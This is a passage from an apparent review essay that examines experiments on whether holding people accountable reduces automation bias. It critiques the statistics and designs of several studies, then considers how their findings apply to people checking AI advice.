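| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
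| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the control group in checking or in the quality of its choices. Its members agreed more strongly that they had checked because they felt responsible, which suggests that the instruction had some effect. But the statement they rated mentioned responsibility "due to the GDPR", and only their instructions had mentioned that law, so their higher score may partly reflect their memory of what they had read.

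The result for checking is imprecise. In the first task, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in detailed pages visited runs from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more, and an increase of 8.20 would nearly double the control group's average. Kupfer and colleagues planned for 90 participants to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but detecting an effect of that size between two groups takes nearly 100 people in each.

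The selection scores are less compatible with a benefit. Approximate intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations run from 0.32 fewer suitable applicants to 0.44 more for the first job, and from 0.60 fewer to 0.06 more for the second. However, the task was easy enough that the control group had little room to improve. The warning did not significantly improve selection either, although people who received it visited more pages.

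It is unclear whether the responsibility instruction changed how often people followed wrong advice. Kupfer and colleagues counted the suitable applicants each participant chose but did not report how many participants chose the two the dashboard had overrated. A participant could also lose a point by misjudging an applicant the dashboard had rated correctly. Omission errors in the W/PANES sense could not occur because the dashboard rated every applicant.

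The researchers excluded four participants for being unusually fast in both tasks, which may also have hidden some of the bias. This is a common way to remove people who aren't taking an experiment seriously, but someone who accepts a dashboard's ratings without checking them will also finish quickly. With about 30 people in each group, losing a few of the most compliant participants could affect the result.

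Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people improve when they are responsible for the process of making a decision but not when they are responsible for its outcome. This does not explain their result well, because they had told the accountable group to expect questions about its reasoning, which is part of the process. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the control group may have felt responsible too, because people in any experiment expect some evaluation. They cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as having met the same difficulty in 2000. But the student experiment still found an effect, so the control group's sense of responsibility cannot be the whole explanation.

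### Sharing resources with an automated agent

Wilkins's 2019 thesis and *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) almost certainly report the same experiment. Erin Chiou supervised the thesis. Both works report 40 participants, half of whom expected to justify their strategy, and the same pattern of results. The article's abstract does not mention the thesis, but treating the two as independent evidence would very likely count the same people twice.

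Participants ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while an automated agent ran another. They could give the agent doctors, nurses or surgeons, and it tended to share as generously as they did. According to Wilkins, the accountable participants gave away an average of 13.9 resources and the others 9.25. The accountable participants treated fewer patients themselves (79.6 compared with 82.6), but their agents treated more (57.95 compared with 53.2).

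Sharing with the agent is not a measure of automation bias, because the agent did not tell participants what was happening or what to do. They had no wrong directive to follow and no missing alert to notice. Whether giving the agent a nurse was a good decision depended on how busy each hospital was. Accountable participants might also share more because generosity is easy to defend in an interview.

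The extra sharing did not clearly improve the joint result either. The two hospitals together treated 137.55 patients in the accountable group and 135.8 in the other, but the difference was not significant.

Wilkins's manipulation check failed. When asked how prepared they were to justify their decisions, the accountable group averaged 5.55 out of seven and the control group 5.95, which was not a significant difference. The question was probably a poor measure of accountability, since people can feel accountable but unprepared. Perceived workload did not differ significantly either, although León and colleagues report that accountable participants took longer to make decisions. Extra time may matter little when choosing a job applicant, but a W/PANES student had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge.

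### Combat identification

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat-identification task, which involves telling friendly forces from enemies. The automated aid was right 60 per cent of the time for some students and 80 per cent for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among those held accountable.

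The lack of a difference between the aids among accountable students does not necessarily mean that accountability reduced errors. Suppose unaccountable students averaged ten errors with the worse aid and six with the better one. Accountable students would show no difference whether they averaged six errors with both aids or ten with both. Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may improve identification, which fits the first possibility, but the published abstract does not give the averages needed to rule out the second.

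The groups were also small, with 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability if they were equal. A true difference of 0.8 standard deviations between the two aids would then fail to reach significance about half the time. To show that accountability changed the effect of reliability, the researchers would need to test whether the gap between the two aids differed with accountability.

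The abstract reports only identification errors, so it does not support Wilkins's claim about both omission and commission errors. Identification errors could include commission errors, if students accepted a wrong label that they could have corrected by looking. But an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time is easier to dismiss than the AMA. Accountable students may have ignored the worse aid and relied on their own eyes, which would hurt their performance with a good aid.

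### From monitoring instruments to judging AI advice

Most users of AI advice consider one recommendation at a time, whereas the W/PANES students had to notice unannounced events while steering. Automation bias does not require divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found it in tasks such as detecting cancer in scans even when people had nothing else to do. But a task that gives a recommendation in every case cannot test whether accountability keeps people looking when no message appears. So even if Le and Kunz are right about commission errors, their results do not apply to omission errors.

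People may also follow wrong advice for different reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found only a weak relationship in 2000 between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. In earlier work by Skitka's group, that belief strongly predicted compliance when people already had all the contradictory information in front of them. Their explanation is that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. Accountability that makes people look harder could therefore help someone using a cockpit display but do less for someone who has already read the evidence and believes that the AI makes better decisions.

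Users of a language model often have no source that they know to be accurate, whereas the W/PANES students could settle a disagreement by looking at a gauge. Accountability can increase the effort people put into checking, but it doesn't give them a reliable source. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question may have to find one before checking the answer, and may give up or accept the answer if the search takes too long.

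Differences in what participants knew about the aid's reliability may help explain why the student experiment found an effect and Kupfer and colleagues did not. Skitka's students usually knew that the AMA could fail and the gauges could not, so a student who expected to justify a commission error would have had no good excuse. Kupfer's responsibility group learned that it had to verify the ratings, but not that such systems make errors. It was no more likely than the control group to say that it had checked for errors. Its members may have thought that a high rating from the dashboard was reason enough to choose an applicant.

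If that explanation is right, accountability should work better when people also know that the aid can be wrong. Kupfer and colleagues could not test this because no group received both messages. Other evidence supports the warning on its own. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told one group how often an AI system was wrong, told another how often it was right, and gave a third no information about its accuracy. Emphasising the risk of error reduced people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Dharanikota and Ilango's first experiment varies both accountability and what people know about the AI, so it could show whether the two work better together.

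In several of these experiments, most or all of the participants were students. One of Le and Kunz's experiments was an exception, with 160 service employees, although an experimental task still lacks the customers and managers to whom employees normally answer. Professionals also make these errors when the accountability is real. Le and Kunz give the example of two lawyers who were fined after submitting court citations that an AI system had invented. Lawyers answer to the court for what they file, and a search would have shown that the cases did not exist. One incident can't show how often accountability fails, because the news does not cover lawyers who remove false citations before filing.

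None of these experiments shows whether the effect would persist in routine work. Kupfer's participants had at most ten minutes for each of two tasks, and nobody asked them the questions they expected about their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues suggest putting errors into an aid and pointing out the ones that users miss. An employer could use such errors to test accountability over several months by randomly choosing which employees must explain their decisions and counting how many planted errors each group accepts.
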